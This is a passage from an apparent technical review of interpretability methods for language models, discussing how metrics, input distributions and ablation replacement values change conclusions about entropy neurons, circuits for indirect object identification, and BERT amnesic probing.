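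The problem got worse when Zhang and Nanda used a harsher corruption, replacing all the names with unrelated ones. The original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability then detected neither head, while logit difference still could. The opposite problem should arise when researchers remove a head from a clean run in which the right answer already has a probability near 1, because the probability can barely rise.

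### Entropy neurons

Some neurons change how confident a model is but have almost no effect on which token it ranks first. Researchers call them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

Each neuron in the last layer adds a vector to the model's state. The model then normalises the state, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get the logits. Entropy neurons add vectors that lie almost entirely in directions the output matrix maps close to zero, which are closely related to the "dark" directions described earlier. These vectors make the state larger but add almost nothing to the logits directly, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks the rest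 of the state, along with all the logits.

For example, let the state be (4, 3, n), where n is the neuron's contribution. The normalisation divides the state by its length, and the two logits are 10 times the first and second numbers of the result. The third number affects the logits only through the length, which is 13 when n = 12 and 5 when the neuron is set to zero.

| | Neuron active (n = 12) | Neuron removed (n = 0) |
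|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3.08 and 2.31 | 8 and 6 |
| Probabilities | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Top answer | first | first |
| Logit difference | 0.77 | 2 |
| Loss if the first answer is right | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Loss if the second answer is right | 1.15 | 2.13 |

Removing the neuron never changes the top answer, so the network does not use it if we measure the effect by accuracy or rank. The network does use it if we measure the effect by KL divergence (0.14 here), logit difference or loss.

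To test this mechanism in real models, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. In GPT-2 Small, this made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including LLaMA 2 7B.

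*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the same mechanism by removing the normalisation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium until it worked with a fixed linear step in place of each normalisation. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the altered model's. Fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons, so the fine-tuning itself probably explains part of the difference. The altered model was also overconfident, as one would expect if it had lost a way to lower its confidence.

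These neurons provide a form of hedging. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that one of the strongest slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is correct and prevents large losses when the model gives high probability to a wrong token. It is especially active on repeated text, where models give very high probability to a single next token. On such text, capping the neuron's activation at its average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

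Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, asked whether entropy neurons also affect the choice between information in the prompt and what a model has learned. Each prompt contains a false sentence, then repeats it with the last word missing, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the context, give "France" from stored knowledge, or produce something else. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages and compared the results with those from doing the same to 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

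| Answer before ablation | Switched to copying: entropy neurons removed (%) | Switched to copying: random neurons removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From stored knowledge | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more than almost all the random sets, and mostly towards copying. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that these neurons suppress copying and play a significant role in determining which of the two sources the model uses. The direction of the effect is well supported in Phi-1.5, but the effect is small, since 99.5% of the answers that came from stored knowledge stayed as they were. The effect also stood out less from that of the random sets in two of the other models they tested, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

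The scores count only changed answers, and entropy neurons should affect that kind of metric least. Shrinking every logit by the same factor cannot change which is largest, so the few changed answers must come from something else the neurons do to the logits. A continuous metric on the same prompts could show a much larger effect on the model's confidence in copying.

### If removal improves performance, was the information used?

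In the small example, removing the neuron lowers the loss by 0.25 when the first answer is right and raises it by 0.98 when the second is right. If the first answer is right about 79% of the time, the average loss stays the same even though the removal changes the loss on every input. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute size of each change. Changes in accuracy can also cancel, because some answers go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right, but the share of answers flipped counts both.

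Even without cancellation, a researcher has to decide whether an improvement in performance counts as evidence of use. If "use" means that the output depends on the information, a change in either direction counts, but if it means that the information helps the network do its task, only a drop does. The second sense is closer to everyday speech, but under it, whether the network uses the information depends on what the researcher considers good performance.

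Head 10.7, one of the two heads that work against the right name, shows how misleading this can be. Judged by indirect object identification alone, it looks like a defect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and found that removing it raises the model's overall loss. The head's main job is to stop the model from repeating words too readily, and it works in three steps:

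1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

In the names task, other heads predict "Mary" by copying it from earlier in the sentence, and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction as it would any other copy. This suppression makes the model's predictions worse on these sentences, although it improves them on ordinary text. To check their account, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except this mechanism, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence.

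The model uses head 10.7 in the names task even though it does better without it. Its output depends on the head in both settings, and the sign of the change in performance shows only whether that dependence helps. An improvement can also be noise, as BERT's slight gain in accuracy without phrase boundaries may have been.

Negative components also distort scores for circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers propose carry out a task. Suppose the helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 3, so the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful components also reaches 3, so it would appear to reproduce the model perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in both directions, but it is also affected by the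 irrelevant variation described above.

### Averaging first or dividing first

Researchers often report how faithful a circuit is as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Over many prompts, they can average the logit differences first and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Writing F for the circuit's logit difference and M for the full model's, the two scores are

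**average(F) / average(M)** and **average(F / M)**

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging the logit differences over the prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

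The first score is an average of the percentages weighted by M, so prompts on which the model has a strong preference dominate it. The second score weights every prompt equally, and a prompt on which the model has almost no preference can produce a very large percentage because M is close to zero.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared averaging first with dividing first on the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had averaged first and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of percent, a variation covered in the next section.

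Both scores are legitimate. The first measures how much of the model's total preference the circuit reproduces, and the second measures how well the circuit does on an average prompt. A few extreme values can distort the second, so a median would describe the typical prompt better. A score near 100% on either measure doesn't mean that the circuit matches the model on each prompt, because prompts above 100% can offset prompts below it.

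### Exploration, confirmation and benchmarks

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend different metrics for different stages of research. In exploration, researchers patch one component after another to find out which ones matter. Many components make small contributions, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most to register them. Components add their results to a shared state, and the logits are close to a linear function of that state. A component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 therefore adds about 1 to the logit difference in the names task whatever the other components do, whereas its effect on probability would depend on all of them.

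Zhang and Nanda add that the logit difference lets researchers decide what to leave out. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, it helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose the right one. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes the head's contribution, but the probability of the right name would include it.

The argument from addition holds only approximately, because the final normalisation rescales the whole sum. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared the true direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on the correct token's logit with estimates that treat the rescaling as fixed. The estimates were off by about half the average size of the effects.

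Logit difference can also improve when a patch merely damages the model's computation. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, where the model confidently prefers the other answer. A patch that disrupts the computation and leaves the model indifferent between the two answers brings the difference to 0, which looks like recovering half of the clean behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the log-probability of each answer separately.

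To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers patch many components at once and test whether the circuit can do the task. Accuracy suits this stage better, since researchers are usually trying to explain how the model gets the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of metric to matter less at this stage, because all metrics should agree if the circuit is right. That is reasonable when the claim is that the circuit produces the right answer. But accuracy is too lenient a test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its confidence, because a circuit without any entropy neurons could pass.

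Many researchers now report a discrete and a continuous metric together. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) checks whether a patch puts the right option first among four and measures how much that option's logit rises relative to the average of the four. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5. Logits reveal components that lower particular options, while probabilities show how the options compare with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

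The main recent benchmark for these methods also uses different metrics for different jobs. It comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part compares methods for finding circuits and uses the logit difference, with a note that no choice is perfect. It defines faithfulness as

**f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))**

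where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. MIB measures f for circuits of many sizes and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards circuits made up of components that help, and CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its harmful parts.

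The gap between these two goals can be large. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition on MIB, one entry reached 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2. Its circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the full model does, as one would expect if they leave out the heads that reduce this preference. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, another entry scored better than a simple baseline on CPR (1.22 to 1.00) but worse on CMD (0.45 to 0.09, where lower is better). In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

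*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. These methods rank components by the size of their effect, so their small circuits include the strongly harmful ones, which lowers f and worsens their CMD score. The objection is fair if the benchmark is meant to test whether a method finds every component that matters, but weaker if the aim is to find a small circuit that behaves like the whole model.

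Later work has mostly kept these conventions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD scores for Llama 3.1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the change in logit difference between clean and corrupted prompts the canonical measure for circuits like the one for indirect object identification.

The other part of MIB tests whether a site holds a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, and mostly uses a form of accuracy. For 17 + 25, the model should answer 42. If researchers patch in the carry from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, a model that adds by carrying should answer 32. The score is the share of such patches that produce the predicted answer. A patch that raised the probability of "32" from 0.01 to 0.45 but left "42" on top would count as a failure, even though it clearly affected the output.

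## Over which inputs is the effect measured?

Whichever metric researchers choose, they usually average it over many inputs. If a network needs a piece of information on only some inputs, the average depends on how often those inputs occur in the test set. This is true even when all the inputs are ordinary and the network handles them well.

### A network with a switch

Suppose a network receives three binary values, X, Z and a switch S. It outputs X when S = 0 and Z when S = 1. X and Z are independent coin flips, and S is 1 on a fraction q of the test inputs. The network gives the correct output for every input.

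To test whether it uses Z, we overwrite its internal copy of Z with a new coin flip. Nothing changes on inputs with S = 0. On inputs with S = 1, the new value is wrong half the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The average loss is

**(1 − q) × 0 + q × ½ = q/2**

| Share of inputs that consult Z (q) | Average loss (points) | Loss on inputs that consult Z (points) | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one changed answer |
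|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 598 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | 5,990 |

The network and the intervention are the same in every row. Two researchers could report losses of 25 points and half a point for the same network, and both would be right about their own test sets. Switching to a more sensitive metric doesn't remove the problem, because the average KL divergence also shrinks in proportion to q. (At q = 0 the measured effect is exactly zero, which raises separate questions about inputs outside the test distribution.)

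The half-point loss here comes entirely from 1% of the inputs, on which the network does no better than chance without Z. In a trained network, a researcher who compared only average losses might well put a loss of this size down to general damage, since removing 36 random directions from BERT's last layer caused a loss of a quarter of a point.

### Hidden and visible words in BERT

BERT learned mainly by predicting words that a mask token had replaced. In the amnesic probing results described earlier, however, the word BERT had to predict was visible in the input, so BERT could largely copy it. Elazar and colleagues also ran the tests with the word hidden, so that BERT had to infer it from the context. Before they removed any information, BERT's accuracy was 94% with the word visible and about 57% with it hidden.

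| Property removed | Word in the input | Directions removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after random removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | visible | 36 | +0.21 | −0.25 |
| Start of a phrase | hidden | 35 | −0.82 | −0.25 |
| End of a phrase | visible | 22 | +0.32 | −0.14 |
| End of a phrase | hidden | 52 | −1.52 | −0.44 |
| Coarse part of speech | visible | 264 | −32.20 | −4.47 |
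| Coarse part of speech | hidden | 240 | −23.70 | −2.43 |

Removing phrase boundaries helped slightly when the word was visible and hurt slightly when it was hidden. The losses with hidden words are small, but they are more than three times as large as those from random removal, and the ratio for KL divergence is similar. This makes sense if BERT needs to know where a phrase begins or ends only when it has to predict a hidden word. The claim that BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries therefore holds at most for visible words.

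Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the size of an effect between the two settings, because they did not control for differences such as the number of directions removed. Which setting shows the larger effect can also depend on how we express it. When part-of-speech information is removed, BERT's accuracy falls by more percentage points if the word is visible, but it also starts higher. As a share of the starting accuracy, the drop is 34% with visible words and 42% with hidden ones.

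The right setting depends on the claim. Inputs with hidden words are closer to BERT's training task, so they suit claims about how it predicts missing words. Inputs with visible words suit claims about the states that researchers usually probe or reuse for other tasks, because those states normally come from complete sentences.

The average also conceals large differences within one setting. Elazar and colleagues broke down the part-of-speech result for hidden words by the class of the missing word:

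| Missing word | Accuracy before (%) | After removing part of speech (%) | After random removal (%) | Loss from removing part of speech (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 40.32 | 33.41 | 40.19 | 6.9 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 | 8.7 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 | 11.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 33.23 | 61.93 | 37.1 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 | 65.7 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 | 73.7 |

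English has only a few conjunctions and determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing a missing word's part of speech narrows the choice far more when the word is a conjunction or determiner. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". It did this for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal.

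The overall loss of 24 points is an average of these class losses, weighted by how common each class is in the test corpus. A test set with nine nouns for every conjunction would show a loss of about 15 points, and one with equal numbers of each would show about 41. The rerun with gentler erasers suggests that these losses are too large, but excess removal doesn't readily explain why they differ between classes, since removing random directions caused similar losses for nouns and conjunctions, 4 and 5 points.

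### One circuit, many prompts

Researchers also choose a set of inputs when they test a circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification scores an average of 87% over 15 sentence templates in two name orders. The orders are called ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. The right answer comes first in ABBA, as in "Mary and John … John gave a bottle of milk to", and second in BABA, as in "John and Mary … John".

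Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers consistently more of the logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Scores also vary widely between individual prompts even without the few extreme percentages mentioned earlier, and the middle half of the scores can span up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

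KL divergence gives a similar picture. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. Besides the circuit for the names task, they tested these two:

- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
- **Docstring:** a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

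For each task, they sampled a million pairs of prompts, ran the circuit on one prompt of each pair, and took the activations outside the circuit from the other prompt. The table gives the results for pairs that differ only in the details the task depends on, such as the names.

| Circuit | Average KL divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
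| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The divergences were much larger when the two prompts could differ in other ways too, which reflects the choice of replacement values.

The names-task prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The greater-than circuit did much better, and even in its ten worst cases, the most likely answers were acceptable years.

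Seven of the ten worst prompts for the names task mention a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with two of the other three prompts, which mention a basketball. But the published account of the circuit gives the object no role, so if the model does depend on the object, it uses information on some prompts that the circuit leaves out.

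### When the model gets the answer wrong

There is more direct evidence that the object matters on a small share of prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits separately on the prompts that the full model gets right and on those it gets wrong. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, or about 0.9%, which is close to the q = 0.01 row for the switch network.

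They tested the published circuit and three that automated methods had found, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. For the published circuit, the figures were 99.5% and 15.2%. Its agreement over all prompts was about 98.8%, so the failure is almost invisible in the overall figure. There were only two names to choose from, so whenever a circuit didn't reproduce the model's error, it chose the correct name.

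One objection is that models tend to make errors when their preference for one answer over another is weak, and in those cases even a slight inaccuracy in a circuit can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was equally weak. This narrowed some of the gaps on other tasks, but on the names task a gap remained for every circuit and type of ablation they tested.

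They then searched for omitted attention heads that would make the published circuit reproduce more errors if added to it. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reached 41% at best.

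The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. For each of these, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Information about the object therefore decides the answer on these prompts, at least in the extended circuit. These prompts make up less than half a percent of the test set, so the effect would barely change an average over all prompts.

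The inputs used to search for a circuit also affect what it contains. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model's errors half the weight in one automated search, the resulting circuits reproduced 37% of errors instead of 9%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2 got 38% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80% of its right answers and only 54% of its wrong ones.

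### Do different inputs need different circuits?

If one circuit fits some prompts badly, researchers can look for a separate circuit for each kind of prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one for each individual prompt in the names task. For each attention head, they identified the earlier components and the directions in their outputs that the head needs in order to attend where it does.

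In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they fell into smaller groups that followed the wording of the template. GPT-2's head 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, appears in both GPT-2 groups but receives different information in each. In BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. In ABBA prompts, the right name comes first, so head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

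Franco and colleagues used a language model to write these descriptions and call them suggestive. If they are correct, then on BABA prompts but not on ABBA prompts, GPT-2 uses the fact that a name comes second in the pair. A test on a mixture of the two would give an average effect that doesn't match the effect on either type of prompt.

But searches run on different inputs can return different circuits even when the model does the same thing on all of them. Suppose a model sends the same information along two routes, either of which is enough. A search that removes one connection at a time can drop whichever route it examines first, after which the other becomes essential. A small difference in the inputs may change which route the search drops. It could then return one route for common words and the other for rare words, even though either route works for both kinds of word.

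Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested for this by varying how common the input words were while keeping the task the same. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must produce the target. They used four bands of word frequency and a control set of words sampled in proportion to their frequency. Three repeats of each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

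At first the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band shared more of their connections than two from different bands, and the difference, though small, was statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% of the two circuits' combined connections within a band and 36.6% across bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

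Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band of words helped that band more than the others. They started from the connections shared by all five bands, added those found for only one, and measured accuracy on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. Only about 1% of these single-band connections turned up in all three repeats. In the four larger models, copying the internal state at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another transferred the answer in at least 94% of cases, about as often as copying within a band.

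Finding no specialised circuits could also mean that the method cannot detect them. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task much like that of the switch network. The first token of the prompt is a cue. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table it memorised during training.

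Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but spared the memorised rule, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. This showed that the two rules relied on different components before any circuit search began. The same search and tests then found a clear difference in all six:

| | Word-frequency bands | Copying and memorised rules |
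|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits for the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between circuits for different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit to other conditions, relative to the benefit to their own | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

The control makes it unlikely that the method missed a large difference between the frequency bands. It is weaker evidence about small differences, because the two rules it compares are very different. A circuit's specific connections still gave their own band an advantage of 2 to 3 points, which disappeared when the ablation used zeros instead of activations from other prompts. The search also made one decision per connection for all token positions, so it would miss cases where bands use the same connection at different positions. Transfer between whole circuits was not always good either. In the largest model, circuits for common words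 reached only 72% accuracy on rarer words, against 92% in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, this asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

Word frequency does affect these models, which reach their final prediction in later layers for rare words. But finding different circuits for different inputs does not by itself show that a model uses different information on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit traced from one kind of prompt works on another. The split by name order has some independent support, since being second in the pair cannot identify a name that comes first, but there is no comparable argument for the split by wording in Pythia. This criticism applies less to the results on worst cases and errors,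 because they come from running the same circuit on different inputs.

### Average, subgroup or worst case

An average suits a claim about how much the information contributes over a stated population of inputs. If people will use the switch network on inputs with q = 0.01, half a percentage point is the correct estimate of the accuracy they would lose without Z. But an intervention that gives every input a 0.5% chance of a wrong answer could cause the same loss. The average therefore doesn't show whether the network depends completely on Z in 1% of cases or is slightly impaired on every input.

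For a claim about how the network works, reporting the effect on a subgroup together with the subgroup's share of the inputs is more informative. Researchers need to define the subgroup without looking at the effects. If they select the inputs with the largest effects, even a random intervention will appear to have a large effect. Subgroups defined by name order or part of speech avoid this problem because they depend only on the input. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, keeping that division for every circuit, and reporting the two groups separately. A researcher who finds a subgroup by searching through results can still test it on new inputs.

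The worst case matters most when someone wants a guarantee. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that a circuit used for safety has to describe the model on all inputs, because an attacker or an optimisation process may seek out the exceptions. Sampling finds only the worst case in the sample, but it can bound a high percentile. For example, a random sample of 1,049 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least six from the worst 1% of the distribution. The sixth-largest divergence in the sample is therefore, with 95% confidence, at least as large as the true 99th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile in the same way, with 99.9% confidence and a tighter margin, takes 31,236 prompts, and still puts no limit on the divergence in the remaining 0.1%.

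The worst case, meaning the largest effect on any input, is a very lenient test of use, because in a large enough sample, removing almost any direction from a trained network will probably change the answer on at least one input. The largest effect of removing a property is therefore evidence that the network uses the property only if it exceeds the largest effect of random removals of the same size on the same inputs.

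## What is put in place of the removed information?

When researchers remove a value from a running network, they have to replace it with another, because the next layer takes a complete vector as input. The replacement usually comes from other inputs, so most tests involve two distributions. Researchers measure the effect on inputs from the test distribution, and they draw or average the replacement values from a reference distribution. Changing only the reference distribution can make a large effect disappear.

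### Zeros, noise, averages and samples

| Ablation | New value | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | everything at the site | nothing |
| Noise | the value that results from adding random noise to some input tokens' representations | part of the information about those tokens | the rest |
| Mean | the site's average over the reference distribution | what varies across the reference distribution | what is constant across it |
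| Resampling | the site's value on another input from the reference distribution | what varies, which it replaces with information about the other input | what is constant |

A network can represent the absence of information by a value other than zero, so zero is not always a neutral replacement. Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, compares the researcher to a spy who can replace a government's coded messages but can't read them. A blank message might cause confusion because nobody ever sends one, whereas a typical past message would pass as routine. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the circuit for indirect object identification, makes a similar point about GPT-2. Later components may rely on a site's average value as a fixed offset, and zeroing the site removes that offset along with the information. Zero ablation gave noisy results in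 the paper's experiments.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. For example, an attention head might write a vector that encodes both that a name comes next and which name it is. Averaging over prompts with different names removes the name's identity but keeps the information that a name comes next.

How much information noise removes depends on how strong the noise is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments on factual recall.

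### The adding network with k fixed

The adding network outputs i + j + k. Suppose k is 5 in every test input, as in (1, 2, 5), and we overwrite the value of k on its way into unit B.

| Replacement for k | Output for (1, 2, 5) | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 5 |
| Average over inputs with k = 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Value from another input with k = 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Average over inputs with k from 0 to 9 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
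| Value from another input with k from 0 to 9 | 3 to 12 | 2.5 |

Zeroing k shifts every output by 5, so k contributes to the sum. Resampling k from the test inputs changes nothing, because every replacement is also 5. The resampling result shows that differences in k don't explain any differences between the outputs on these inputs, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use k.

The last two rows use a wider reference distribution, and both detect k. The average of 4.5 has little effect only because it happens to be close to 5. If k were fixed at 9, the same replacement would shift the output by 4.5.

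### A compiled transformer

The same ambiguity affected a test of algorithms that search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such algorithm, ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output, replacing the value on one connection at a time. If the replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

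Checking such algorithms requires networks whose true circuit is known. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One of their programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks over the tokens so far. The head also receives the input directly, but uses only the tokens' positions from it.

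Zeroing this connection removes the position information, so the head can no longer select which tokens to average. Resampling it has no effect, because the third token has the same position code in every input. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Conmy and colleagues' true circuit included connections that matter only under zero ablation, which replaces removed values with zeros. ACDC recovered this circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zero ablation, but did poorly when it used resampling, which substitutes values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues kept resampling but removed those connections from the true circuit. ACDC and two other algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a second program that reverses a list. Miller and colleagues had also changed the other two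 algorithms to score connections rather than whole components, which may explain part of those algorithms' improvement. ACDC already scored connections, so that change can't explain its improvement.

We know what this network computes because we can read its program, and the head does use the positions in the ordinary sense of the word. Resampling misses this because a token's position code never varies between inputs. Replacing the connection's value with zeros detects it, and so would copying the value from a different token position. The copied value would give the head wrong positions but would still be one that the network really produces.

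### What the reference prompts hold constant

In a language model, the reference prompts decide which information a patch can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from the same sentence in Italian finds the parts that represent the language, and may leave the recall of the fact intact. They give a similar list for the names task, where the clean prompt has the pattern "John and Mary … John" and the right answer is "Mary":

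| Reference prompt | What it changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the right name is now John, who comes first | the identity and position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Mary | the right name is now John, who still comes second | its identity but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | no name occurs twice | the detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the names, and none occurs twice | all of these |

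A name comes next in every one of these prompts, so none of them can reveal the components that make the model output a name rather than some other word.

Wang and colleagues chose the pattern in the last row. They replaced every component outside their circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. In the names task itself, one name occurs twice in every prompt, so averages over that task would have kept this fact, which helps to solve it. They also averaged separately within each sentence template to keep the grammatical information specific to each position. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, which is where the published figure of 87% comes from.

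Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices:

- Copying values from individual three-name prompts instead of averaging them lowered the score.
- Averaging over more prompts raised it. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.
- Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially. When this test also distinguished token positions, the median was well over 100%.

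Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The first two changes concern the replacement value, and the others concern the site. All the changes are plausible. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so the version with a median over 100% best matches their hypothesis. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang's group trust the circuit less and might have led them to include different connections.

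Resampling can also give the model evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, as random guessing would. When they instead copied the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because the model confidently named that athlete's sport. The lower accuracy doesn't mean that more information was lost. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, far below its score with averages.

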